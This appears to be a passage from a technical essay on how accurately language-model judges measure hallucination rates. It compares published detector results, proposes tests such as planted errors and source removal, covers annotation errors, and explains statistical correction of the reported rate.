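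In one case, an article reported that people on welfare payments accounted for half of the income of a company called Radio Rentals. The summary left out "half of", implying that they accounted for all of it, but ChatGPT judged the summary consistent when asked a yes-or-no question. When the researchers showed ChatGPT the same summary next to a correct one and asked which was more consistent, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion.

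Relying on shared words can also cause false alarms. In one of the six datasets, the summaries reworded their articles much more freely, and ChatGPT was more likely to answer "inconsistent". Luo and colleagues think the lower overlap is the main reason. A judge with this bias would rate a system that copies sentences higher than one that paraphrases them, even if both were equally faithful.

Prompted models also tend to call claims supported when the claims are familiar from their training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the premise in each pair with one that no longer supported the claim. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers also asked each model, without showing it a premise, whether the claim was true,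 false or unknown. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had called the claim true.

The three models in that experiment were LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, so having hundreds of billions of parameters did not remove the bias. They are old models, and each was given only four worked examples. The examples were included because the models' answers were sometimes close to random without them. A judge with this bias would pass claims that are true but missing from the source, such as the correct election year in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, so a model that added well-known facts would appear more faithful than it was.

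McKenna and colleagues found another shortcut, based on how common words are. A specific statement often entails a more general one, as "sprint" entails "run", and general words are usually more common. The models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the claim used a more common expression than the premise. Because this shortcut often gives the right answer, it is hard to notice on an ordinary test.

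Small classifiers are also limited by their training data. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier trained on single sentences does not learn to use a whole article, even when the article fits in its window. Small prompted models also have trouble combining facts. On Yang and Huang's hardest set, where false answers combine facts that are each correct separately, Qwen3-0.6B scored 49% when answering directly, no better than guessing, and 66% in its reasoning mode. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much larger model, scored 44%.

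A judge that distinguishes claims well can still call nearly everything supported if its threshold is badly placed. Suppose a judge scores most supported claims around 0.9 and most unsupported ones around 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would separate them, but the common choice of 0.5 passes nearly everything. Even a threshold that gives good accuracy may give a poor estimate of the hallucination rate. Yang and Huang's own method stayed at about 80% accuracy on their hardest set for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, although raising the threshold normally flags more claims.

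### How readily prompted judges agree

Instruction-following models may also tend to approve whatever they are asked to check. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this "agreeableness bias" and measures it on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges, which included the best models available, accepted more than 96% of the valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If 20% of outputs were invalid, a judge with these rates would report at most about 8% as invalid.

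Assessing feedback on a program is harder than checking most claims against a news article, so these figures may not apply to hallucination rates. In a more direct and more recent test, Liu, Xue and colleagues ran six judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, 35% of which contained a hallucination. Five were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model. The derived rates below come from the published error rates.

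| Judge | Share of faithful responses passed | Share of hallucinated responses passed | Balanced accuracy | Derived rate (true rate 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 97% | 60% | 68.2% | 16% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 93% | 41% | 75.8% | 25% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 97% | 31% | 82.7% | 26% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 86% | 21% | 82.5% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71% | 6% | 82.7% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30% | 2% | 64.0% | 80% |

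Clef comes closest to calling nearly everything supported, while GPT-6 Luna passes less than a third of the faithful responses. Current judges therefore aren't all biased toward "supported", and an evaluator has to measure the direction of a particular judge's bias.

Balanced accuracy would not reveal which way a judge errs. Perplexity's model, Jev and GPT-6 Sol have balanced accuracies within 0.2 points of one another, yet their derived hallucination rates are 26%, 37% and 52%. Some of GPT-6 Sol's apparent false alarms may be real hallucinations that the annotators missed. Parameter count does not seem to explain the differences either, though only two of the five developers give one. Clef and Perplexity's model both have 27 billion parameters, but Clef passes almost twice as many of the hallucinated responses.

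A lenient judge tends to miss less obvious hallucinations. Perplexity's model caught 96% of the responses in which annotators had marked three or more hallucinated passages, but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 99% and 91%. Perplexity's model caught 42% of the responses in which all the marked passages were subtle, such as a word that slightly changes the meaning.

A lenient judge can distort comparisons between systems. Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 85% on responses written by Llama-2 models, but only 54% on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It rarely raised false alarms on RAGTruth, so it must have missed most of the GPT models' hallucinations. GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and 80% on the same two groups. A lenient judge may therefore understate hallucination rates most for the better systems, if their remaining errors are harder to spot. Some other difference in the GPT responses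 may also explain the Perplexity model's lower accuracy on them.

Stronger judges are less prone to some other biases but not free of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on choosing the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding harmless padding to an answer also affected the small model far more. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96). However, choosing between answers is a different task from checking one against a source, and eight judges on one dataset can't show that greater ability reduces the bias.

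### Does a larger judge do better?

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared trained detectors and prompted language models on four sets of human-labelled summaries, including RAGTruth's. The table gives the results when each judge assessed a whole summary at once. The prompted models used instructions adapted from Luo and colleagues' ChatGPT study.

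The last column is again derived, this time from the balanced accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) that Tamber and colleagues publish. Given that 204 of the 900 summaries are hallucinated, those two scores determine how many summaries a judge flagged.

| Judge | Parameters | Balanced accuracy, average of four sets | Balanced accuracy, RAGTruth | Derived rate, RAGTruth (true rate 23%) |
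|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 64.4% | 10% |
| AlignScore-base | 125 million | 62.1% | 57.6% | 9% |
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 58.3% | 52.8% | 2% |
| MiniCheck-Roberta-L | 355 million | 62.5% | 66.3% | 42% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 79.4% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5, prompted | 7 billion | 65.7% | 67.6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1, prompted | 8 billion | 58.2% | 63.7% | 61% |
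| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 62.5% | 61.6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3, prompted | 70 billion | 73.2% | 81.3% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5, prompted | 72 billion | 75.3% | 81.3% | 23% |
| o3-mini-high, prompted | Not disclosed | 76.2% | 83.2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Not disclosed | 77.4% | 85.1% | 31% |

The judges with up to 11 billion parameters would report hallucination rates from 2% to 61% on RAGTruth, while the last four would report 20% to 31%. Qwen-2.5 with 72 billion parameters gets the rate almost exactly right and, unlike MiniCheck-FT5 in the earlier table, also classifies most summaries correctly.

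Training a model as a detector can make up for its small size. HHEM-2.1-Open, the smallest detector here, has a higher average than the prompted Llama-3.1 model, which has about 70 times as many parameters. Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, slightly outscores the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger trained detectors aren't always better, though. TrueTeacher is a hundred times the size of HHEM-2.1-Open and has a lower average.

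The comparison is not entirely neutral. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which developed HHEM, and HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth's training set. But the articles in FaithBench, one of the four sets, were selected based on disagreements among judges that included HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o, which may have lowered these three judges' scores on it.

The prompt matters for large judges as well. Tamber and colleagues also tried instructions from FACTS Grounding, another benchmark of faithfulness, and the derived rates for the four largest judges then ranged from 14% to 45% instead of 20% to 31%. The rate derived from Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters dropped from 61% to 24%, which is almost correct, but the model's balanced accuracy was still only 63%.

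### Two papers, different scores for the same judges

Some of the detectors in this comparison also appear in Yang and Huang's table. The two papers' results for TrueTeacher agree closely, with derived rates of 15% and 16%, but one paper has probably swapped the names of the two AlignScore models. Yang and Huang's precision and recall for AlignScore-Base imply a balanced accuracy of 52.8% and a macro-F1 of 49.6%, exactly the figures Tamber and colleagues give for AlignScore-large. Yang and Huang's figures for AlignScore-Large also match Tamber and colleagues' figures for AlignScore-base exactly. The judge that would report 2% may therefore be the larger model, so the tables don't show whether size helps AlignScore on whole summaries.

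The results for HHEM-2.1-Open differ far more. It would report 98% according to Yang and Huang's figures and 10% according to Tamber and colleagues'. Both papers also test it in other arrangements:

| How HHEM-2.1-Open was used | Paper | Derived rate (true rate 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole summary | Tamber and colleagues | 10% |
| Inside a method that groups related passages first | Yang and Huang | 19% |
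| On separate claims, extracted by Llama-3.3 | Tamber and colleagues | 59% |
| On separate claims, in a method called RAGAS Faithfulness | Yang and Huang | 74% |
| As a baseline on its own | Yang and Huang | 98% |

All five rates describe the same 900 summaries. Much of the spread comes from the unit the judge assesses. If one flagged claim is enough to flag a summary, false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, AlignScore-large's rate rises from 2% on whole summaries to 64% on separate claims, so the same small judge can badly understate or overstate the hallucination rate.

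The unit may not explain the 98%. A different threshold, a different way of cutting the article or a different wording of the claim could each have lowered the scores. Yang and Huang's own method turns a response into a claim of the form "The answer to [question] is: [answer]", which is an odd way to present a summary. They may or may not have used that wording for the baseline. The classifier works reasonably well inside their method, so the 98% it produced when used alone probably reflects the set-up more than the limits of a small model.

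### Making small judges better

Using several weak judges instead of one may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the estimated correlation between votes was at least 0.94 when all the voters were copies of a Qwen3 model, so a majority vote added very little. Liu, Xue and colleagues had three different decision models vote on the RAGTruth responses, and the majority did worse than the best of the three alone.

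When Perplexity's model decided most cases and Jev decided only the 20% on which that model was least confident, balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%. This cost just over 1% as much as using GPT-6 Sol. The 20% share was chosen on the same responses used for testing, but choosing it on separate responses lowered the result by only 0.4 points.

Training on human labels can change a judge much more. In Yang and Huang's table, a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data, has a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 54.9% on the summaries. It would give a hallucination rate of 19%, much closer to the true 23% than the 70% from prompted GPT-4-turbo. RAG-HAT, another detector trained on labelled hallucinations, would give 17%. Both still miss at least 40% of the hallucinated summaries. Training does not guarantee an accurate rate, since Luna, also a trained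 detector, would give 43%.

A small model trained on ordinary labelled examples may not learn what decides the label. A faithful answer about a library and an unfaithful one about a football club also differ in subject, length and style, and the model could learn from any of those instead. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, address this by pairing each training example with a nearly identical one that has the opposite label. For the library notice, the pair might be "The renovation took eleven months" and "The renovation took two years".

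A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the second version of each response. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two versions in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both comparisons confirm the intended labels. The small judge trains jointly on two tasks, judging a single response and choosing which of two responses meets a criterion such as containing no hallucination. In use, it judges only single responses.

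Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way for six separate criteria. These are the macro-F1 scores for hallucination:

| Judge | Training for this criterion | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single responses | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pairs only | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single responses and pairs | 99.6% |
| GPT 5.6 | None | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 91.0% |

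The trained 8-billion-parameter judge beat the much larger general models on this test. It averaged 90.4% across all six criteria, compared with 78.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the general models. The judge had trained on examples from the same datasets as the test, while the general models had only written instructions, so part of its lead comes from learning how strictly each dataset applies its labels.

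The hallucination examples came from HaluEval, a dataset that includes hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on purpose. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from the ones that models produce unprompted. Recognising the style of a deliberate error is probably easier than finding a dropped "half of" in an otherwise accurate summary. Anyone using such a judge to measure a hallucination rate would first need to test it on naturally written text, ideally from the systems it will assess.

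## Testing a judge before trusting its rate

An evaluator can find many of a judge's faults before anyone labels an output by hand. The tests below start with the one that takes the least work. Running them in order is useful because a fault that shows up early will also spoil the later results.

### Count the tokens

Before the first run, the evaluator should count the tokens in every input, including the instructions, claim and source, using the judge's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens for that model). Many tools let the user turn off automatic truncation, so that an input that is too long causes an error instead of being cut silently. If some inputs have to be cut, the evaluator should log each one's length before and after, and which end was cut.

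If every input fits in the judge's window, the window isn't distorting the rate. If some don't, the evaluator can compare the rates on cut and uncut inputs, but a difference may also arise because the tested model makes more mistakes on long sources. A cleaner check is to take sources that fit, cut them by the same proportion as the long ones, and judge the same claims again. Any difference then comes from the cut, apart from a few verdicts that a prompted judge may change at random. Liu, He and colleagues found that the gap between their truncating detector and their full-length one widened as documents got longer, so the longest sources deserve the most attention.

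### Plant errors at known places

Natural hallucinations are awkward test material. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are infrequent and unpredictable, vary across models and cost a lot to annotate. An evaluator can instead take claims that the source supports and put errors into them:

| Kind of error | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The renovation took eleven months | The renovation took nine months |
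| Swapped name | The city council paid most of the cost | The county council paid most of the cost |
| Added fact | The library reopened in March 2025 | The library reopened in March 2025 with a children's reading room |

A language model can write test claims with deliberate errors in bulk. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) gives separate prompts for five kinds of error, including wrong entities, wrong circumstances and material from outside the source. Someone still has to check the results. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) names error injection as one cause of wrong labels in benchmarks. For example, if the model changes "eleven months" to "almost a year", the claim is still supported, so a judge that passes it is right even if the claim is labeled unsupported.

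To test position, the evaluator can insert the library notice at the start, middle or end of a longer council report, and vary the report's length by adding sections on other subjects. The claims and their evidence then stay the same, and only the position and length change. (Simply using facts from different parts of ordinary documents would mix up position with content, since the end of a report often holds different kinds of facts from the beginning.)

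The judge should be tested on both the original and altered versions of each claim. Flagging the altered version is weak evidence on its own, because a strict judge that wasn't given the notice would flag the original too.

| Original claim | Altered claim | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Flagged | The judge found the passage and used it |
| Passed | Passed | The judge missed the error, and passes claims it cannot check |
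| Flagged | Flagged | The judge missed the evidence, and flags claims it cannot check |
| Flagged | Passed | The judge is reacting to something other than the evidence |

One plot shows the share of altered claims caught and another shows the share of original claims passed, both against position in the source, with a separate line for each source length. If the judge reads only the beginning of the source, one of the plots will drop sharply at the point where the judge stops reading. A dip in the middle suggests that the judge reads the whole source but uses the middle badly. Added facts have no position because nothing in the source bears on them, so they belong in a plot against length alone. If the judge catches fewer of them as sources get longer, it may be mistaking unrelated passages for support.

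Each point in the plots needs to be based on enough claims. If the judge catches 40 of 50 altered claims, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, so small differences between points don't mean much.

Testing a judge on rewordings that keep the meaning is also useful, because it shows what causes false alarms. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o reword summaries in seven such ways. MiniCheck's scores barely changed for most of these, but it had trouble with equivalent negations, such as "the library is no longer closed" for "the library has reopened", especially in legal texts. UniEval, another scoring method, handled these negations badly in all three domains tested. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased.

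### Why planted errors can be too easy

A judge that misses planted errors will probably miss natural ones too, but one that catches planted errors may still miss natural ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested how well models locate hallucinated words of both kinds in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a small change to a clean text, whereas a model's own mistake tends to fit the text around it. The models ranked much the same on both kinds, so planted errors may still help in choosing between judges. The gap may be smaller for checking text against a document, which is a different task.

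Hallucinations created for a test are easier to detect when the method of making them is cruder. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), detectors that compared only the general meaning of an answer and its source could spot hallucinations made by swapping answers between questions. They could not separate good answers from bad ones when the bad ones were plausible false answers written by ChatGPT.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes a middle way called semi-natural. The evaluator makes mistakes more likely, for instance by withholding the passage that answers a question, but the model still produces the errors itself. However, withholding a passage produces some kinds of error more often than others.

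A detector's skill on planted errors can carry over to natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained its detectors only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. One of them, based on Qwen3-32B, then found all 20 genuine hallucinations that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews. But it also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, which the share of errors caught doesn't reveal. It would therefore report a hallucination rate of about 23% when the true rate was under 2%.

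### Take the source away

The next test replaces each source with an empty text or, better, with a source from an unrelated item. Almost every claim should now be unsupported. If the judge keeps passing claims, it is relying on outside knowledge or on how plausible the claims sound. A judge that flags everything would also do well on this test, so the evaluator needs to compare these verdicts with the judge's verdicts on the original sources.

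Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ran a version of this test on DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier. They trained it on 21,000 examples from HaluEval and tested it on 4,500 others. Then they removed the source from every test example, kept the original labels, and ran the same classifier again. A high score without the source means the classifier could guess the label from the question and answer alone.

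| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1% |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 | 24% |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.82 | 10% |

Chundru and Biswas take the overall drop as confirmation that the classifier uses the source. That seems right for summaries. Half of HaluEval's examples are hallucinated, so a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, and the classifier's 0.73 without the source is not much better. The question-answering result suggests otherwise, since the classifier did almost as well without the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers. The classifier may also have learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes a deliberately false answer.

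*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives another reason to suspect the wording. A simple measure of the words shared between an answer and the reference answer separated HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, was 0.98. The same measure did no better than chance on two benchmarks of answers that models had written freely. The measure had the reference answer to compare with, an advantage an ordinary judge lacks, but the contrast shows how much easier constructed answers can be to judge.

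A judge with this weakness can fail badly on new material. When Chundru and Biswas tried their classifier on 106 biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, it labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated. The published accuracy and F1 imply that these included every supported claim. Using the classifier would have given a hallucination rate close to 100%, when the true rate was about 35%.

Chundru and Biswas also used the classifier to measure whether training could make another model hallucinate less. The measured rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But the training had taught that model to prefer HaluEval's correct answers to its false ones, the same distinction the classifier had learned. If both models had partly learned a difference in style, the rate would fall even without the answers becoming more faithful. Chundru and Biswas warn that this was not an independent test.

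### Change what the source says

A judge may use the source only when it agrees with what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on thirteen language models in *Judging Against the Reference*. Each model judged whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one, such as another person's name, and wrote an answer to match it. The judge should accept that answer, because its only task is to compare the two.

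These are accuracies on science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. The biggest problem was that judges rejected answers that matched the replaced reference. In a hallucination test, these rejections would be false alarms. The drop in score almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges were able to follow the task. Larger models were not consistently better, and detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

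An evaluator can do the same with documents by changing a well-known fact in the source and having the judge check two claims, one that repeats the change and one that gives the true fact. The judge should pass the first and flag the second. A document gives the judge more evidence than a one-line reference, so the judge may be less likely to reject the changed fact. But real sources do sometimes contradict common knowledge, for example when a report is newer than the judge's training data.

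### Separate contradicted claims from absent ones

A judge can reject a claim that contradicts the source by finding the conflicting passage, but to reject a claim the source doesn't address, it has to establish that nothing in the whole text supports it. A single sensitivity figure doesn't show how well the judge detects each kind of claim, so the evaluator should calculate the rate of false entailment separately for each.

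*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) does this with PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about 85 decisions by New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what the case shows, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 supported claims, using notes from real legal briefs as examples, and then altered them with access to the full decision. About half of the final claims contradict the decision. Some of these swap one name for another from the same decision, reverse the outcome, or credit the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Another quarter add a plausible detail, an argument or a precedent that is absent from the decision.

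Seven models read each full decision with one claim and labelled the claim supported, refuted or not found. The middle columns give the share of unsupported claims that each model called supported. The last column combines these shares for a more typical mix, with four absent claims for every contradicted one. This is the ratio of fabrications to contradictions that Ding and colleagues found in ordinary summaries.

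| Model | Contradicted claims | Absent claims | Both, in PARCEL's mix | Both, with four absent to one contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% | 3.47% | 3.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% | 3.97% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% | 4.36% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.95% | 12.60% | 6.17% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% | 8.96% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% | 9.98% | 11.2% |
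| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.42% | 48.76% | 19.21% | 39.9% |

All seven models passed absent claims more often than contradicted ones. GLM-4.7 was the best at rejecting contradictions but passed absent claims at eight times the rate. Llama-3.3-70B did reasonably well on contradictions but passed almost half of the absent claims, which is hard to tell from its overall accuracy of 81%. In PARCEL, contradictions outnumber absent claims two to one, so the combined pass rate makes most of these models look better than they would on a more typical mix. On that mix, the rate roughly doubles for GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, and GLM-4.7 falls behind Kimi K2 Thinking.

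Invented precedents were the hardest kind to label correctly. Llama-3.3-70B got 24% of them right, and Gemini 3 Flash 95%. (A model that called an invented precedent "refuted" got the label wrong but would still have counted it as unsupported, so these scores can make a judge look worse than it would be for measuring a rate.)

Some of the false entailments are errors only under the benchmark's definition of support. One decision says that a defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim describes the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section covers that offense, but the benchmark counts the claim as absent because the decision doesn't say so. Most of the models labeled the claim supported. An evaluator who accepts common legal knowledge as support might agree with them.

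### Compare the judge with human labels

Every test so far uses artificial material. To learn how the judge does on the texts it will actually measure, people have to label some of the evaluator's own outputs, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labels from a public benchmark are a poor substitute, because a judge's errors depend on who wrote the text. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compares human error rates with those that judges reported for the same systems. These results are for answers based on CNN and Daily Mail articles:

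| System | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo as judge | MiniCheck-Roberta as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.8% | 7.1% | 26.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 17.4% | 25.4% |

MiniCheck-Roberta overstated the hallucination rate by 7 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 12 for Mistral-7B and 21 for Llama-2-70B. It gave Llama-2-70B a slightly higher rate than Mistral-7B, whose true rate is almost three times as high. An evaluator who had tested the judge on only one of these systems would have been wrong about its bias on the others.

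Human labels are expensive, and if unsupported claims are rare, a random sample contains few of them. If 5% of claims are unsupported, 200 random claims contain about ten unsupported ones. If the judge catches five of those ten, its observed sensitivity is 50%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the judge could be missing most unsupported claims or catching most of them. The specificity estimate is much more precise because it uses the other 190 claims. If the judge passes 186 of them, the interval is about 95% to 99%. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 points either way takes about 100 unsupported claims, which means labelling about 2,000 random claims.

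### Sample more from the flagged claims

An evaluator can find more errors for the same effort by labelling a larger share of the claims that the judge has flagged. Suppose the judge has checked 10,000 claims, flagging 400 and passing 9,600. Annotators label 200 from the first group and 400 from the second:

| | Claims in group | Claims labelled | Found unsupported | Each label stands for | Estimated unsupported in group |
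|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 125 | 2 claims | 250 |
| Passed | 9,600 | 400 | 10 | 24 claims | 240 |

The sample contains half of the flagged claims but only a twenty-fourth of the passed ones, so each label needs a weight equal to the number of claims it represents. With these weights, the judge caught about 250 of 490 unsupported claims, a sensitivity of 51%, and the true rate is about 4.9%. Unweighted labels would give a sensitivity of 93% (125 of 135) and a rate of 22.5%.

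Checking the passed claims is essential because every hallucination the judge missed is among them. In this example, the estimate of 240 missed hallucinations comes from only ten that the annotators found, each counted as 24. The 95% interval for the share of passed claims that are unsupported is about 1.2% to 4.6%. If we treat the other figures as exact, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to 68%.

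A simple random sample of 600 claims would give an only slightly wider range, about 31% to 69%. Labelling many more flagged claims would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the passed claims. A more efficient design divides the passed claims further, for example by the judge's score or by a second, stricter judge's verdict, and samples most from the part where misses are likely. Every part must still be included, with its own weight.

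Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per item to review difficult cases. At that pace, 600 claims would take each annotator 40 hours.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had four language models relabel samples from four datasets, and two experts reviewed every item on which the models disagreed with the original label. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 17% for the dataset containing Maynez and colleagues' annotations of BBC summaries. In another dataset, the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with a source that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

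Even a few annotation errors can make a good judge look bad when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and annotators label all 50 correctly but also wrongly mark 19 (2%) of the other 950 as unsupported. A perfect judge would flag the 50 unsupported claims and pass the 19 mislabeled ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 50 out of 69, or 72%.

Seo and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they reviewed 344 items on which at least one capable model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that passed an automatic check. The model was wrong in only 68. The rest were mislabelled or ambiguous, and they account for MiniCheck's drop in rank. In the part of the data that came from one set of news summaries, the review reduced the number of items labelled unsupported from 47 to 21.

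Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, since people who rate whole summaries tend to forgive single errors. On another benchmark in *Averaging Bias*, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, and most of the flags an annotator checked were correct. When a judge catches such an error, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm and lowers the judge's score.

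The labels may also be accurate but measure something different from what the judge measures, as with the NLI model in the data from Valjakka and colleagues. The same mismatch can occur with a capable judge. When prompted to check whether the short reference answer supported everything in an answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 factually correct answers by Mistral-7B. When prompted to check for factual errors, it flagged 40. Valjakka and colleagues recommend validating any automatic judge on a small set of human labels that use the intended definition.

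To check their own labels, they had a second annotator independently label 300 of the 900 answers. Agreement was strong (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the main results rely on the first annotator alone, and the two did not resolve their differences into a joint set of labels.

A better set has two people label every claim independently and then discuss their disagreements. They can also recheck claims where the judge disagrees with them, which is where Nahum and colleagues found so many mistakes. But if they recheck only those claims, every correction will raise the judge's measured accuracy, and errors that the judge and the annotators share will remain. They should also recheck a random sample of the claims on which everyone agreed, without being told which group each claim came from.

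## Correcting the rate and reporting it

An evaluator who has estimated a judge's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* from human labels can work backwards from the reported rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every claim were supported. Dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 then scales the result back up to the full range.

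With the weak judge from the earlier example (*s* = 0.20, *c* = 0.98), the measured rate was 5.6% when the true rate was 20%. The correction gives (0.056 − 0.02) / 0.18 = 0.20, which is the true rate.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.18 also multiplies any error in the reported rate by 5.6. With 1,000 claims, the reported rate of 5.6% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.7 percentage points. The correction raises this to 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. About 100 human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

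That calculation treats *s* and *c* as known, but they are estimates too, and small errors in them matter a great deal:

| Assumed *s* | Assumed *c* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 28% |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | Below zero |

If a judge catches 8 of 40 claims labelled unsupported, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%, so the labels would not rule out any of the first three rows.

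Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Write *r* for the reported rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *n* for the number of claims judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled. Then the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately:

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

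Suppose people label 200 random claims and find 40 unsupported. The labels alone give a rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points. With the weak judge, the corrected rate then has a standard error of 9.5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate much less precise.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can check an unlimited number of claims. If *s* and *c* are equal, both must be at least 85%, which is enough only when the true rate is near 50%. By the same formula, both must be about 89% when it is 20%, and 96% when it is 5%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

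The correction fails when *s* + *c* = 1. Such a judge flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its reported rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. The AlignScore model that flagged only 19 of the 900 RAGTruth summaries came close to this, with *s* + *c* − 1 equal to 0.055. If it had flagged five more summaries by chance, the corrected rate would have risen by 10 points.

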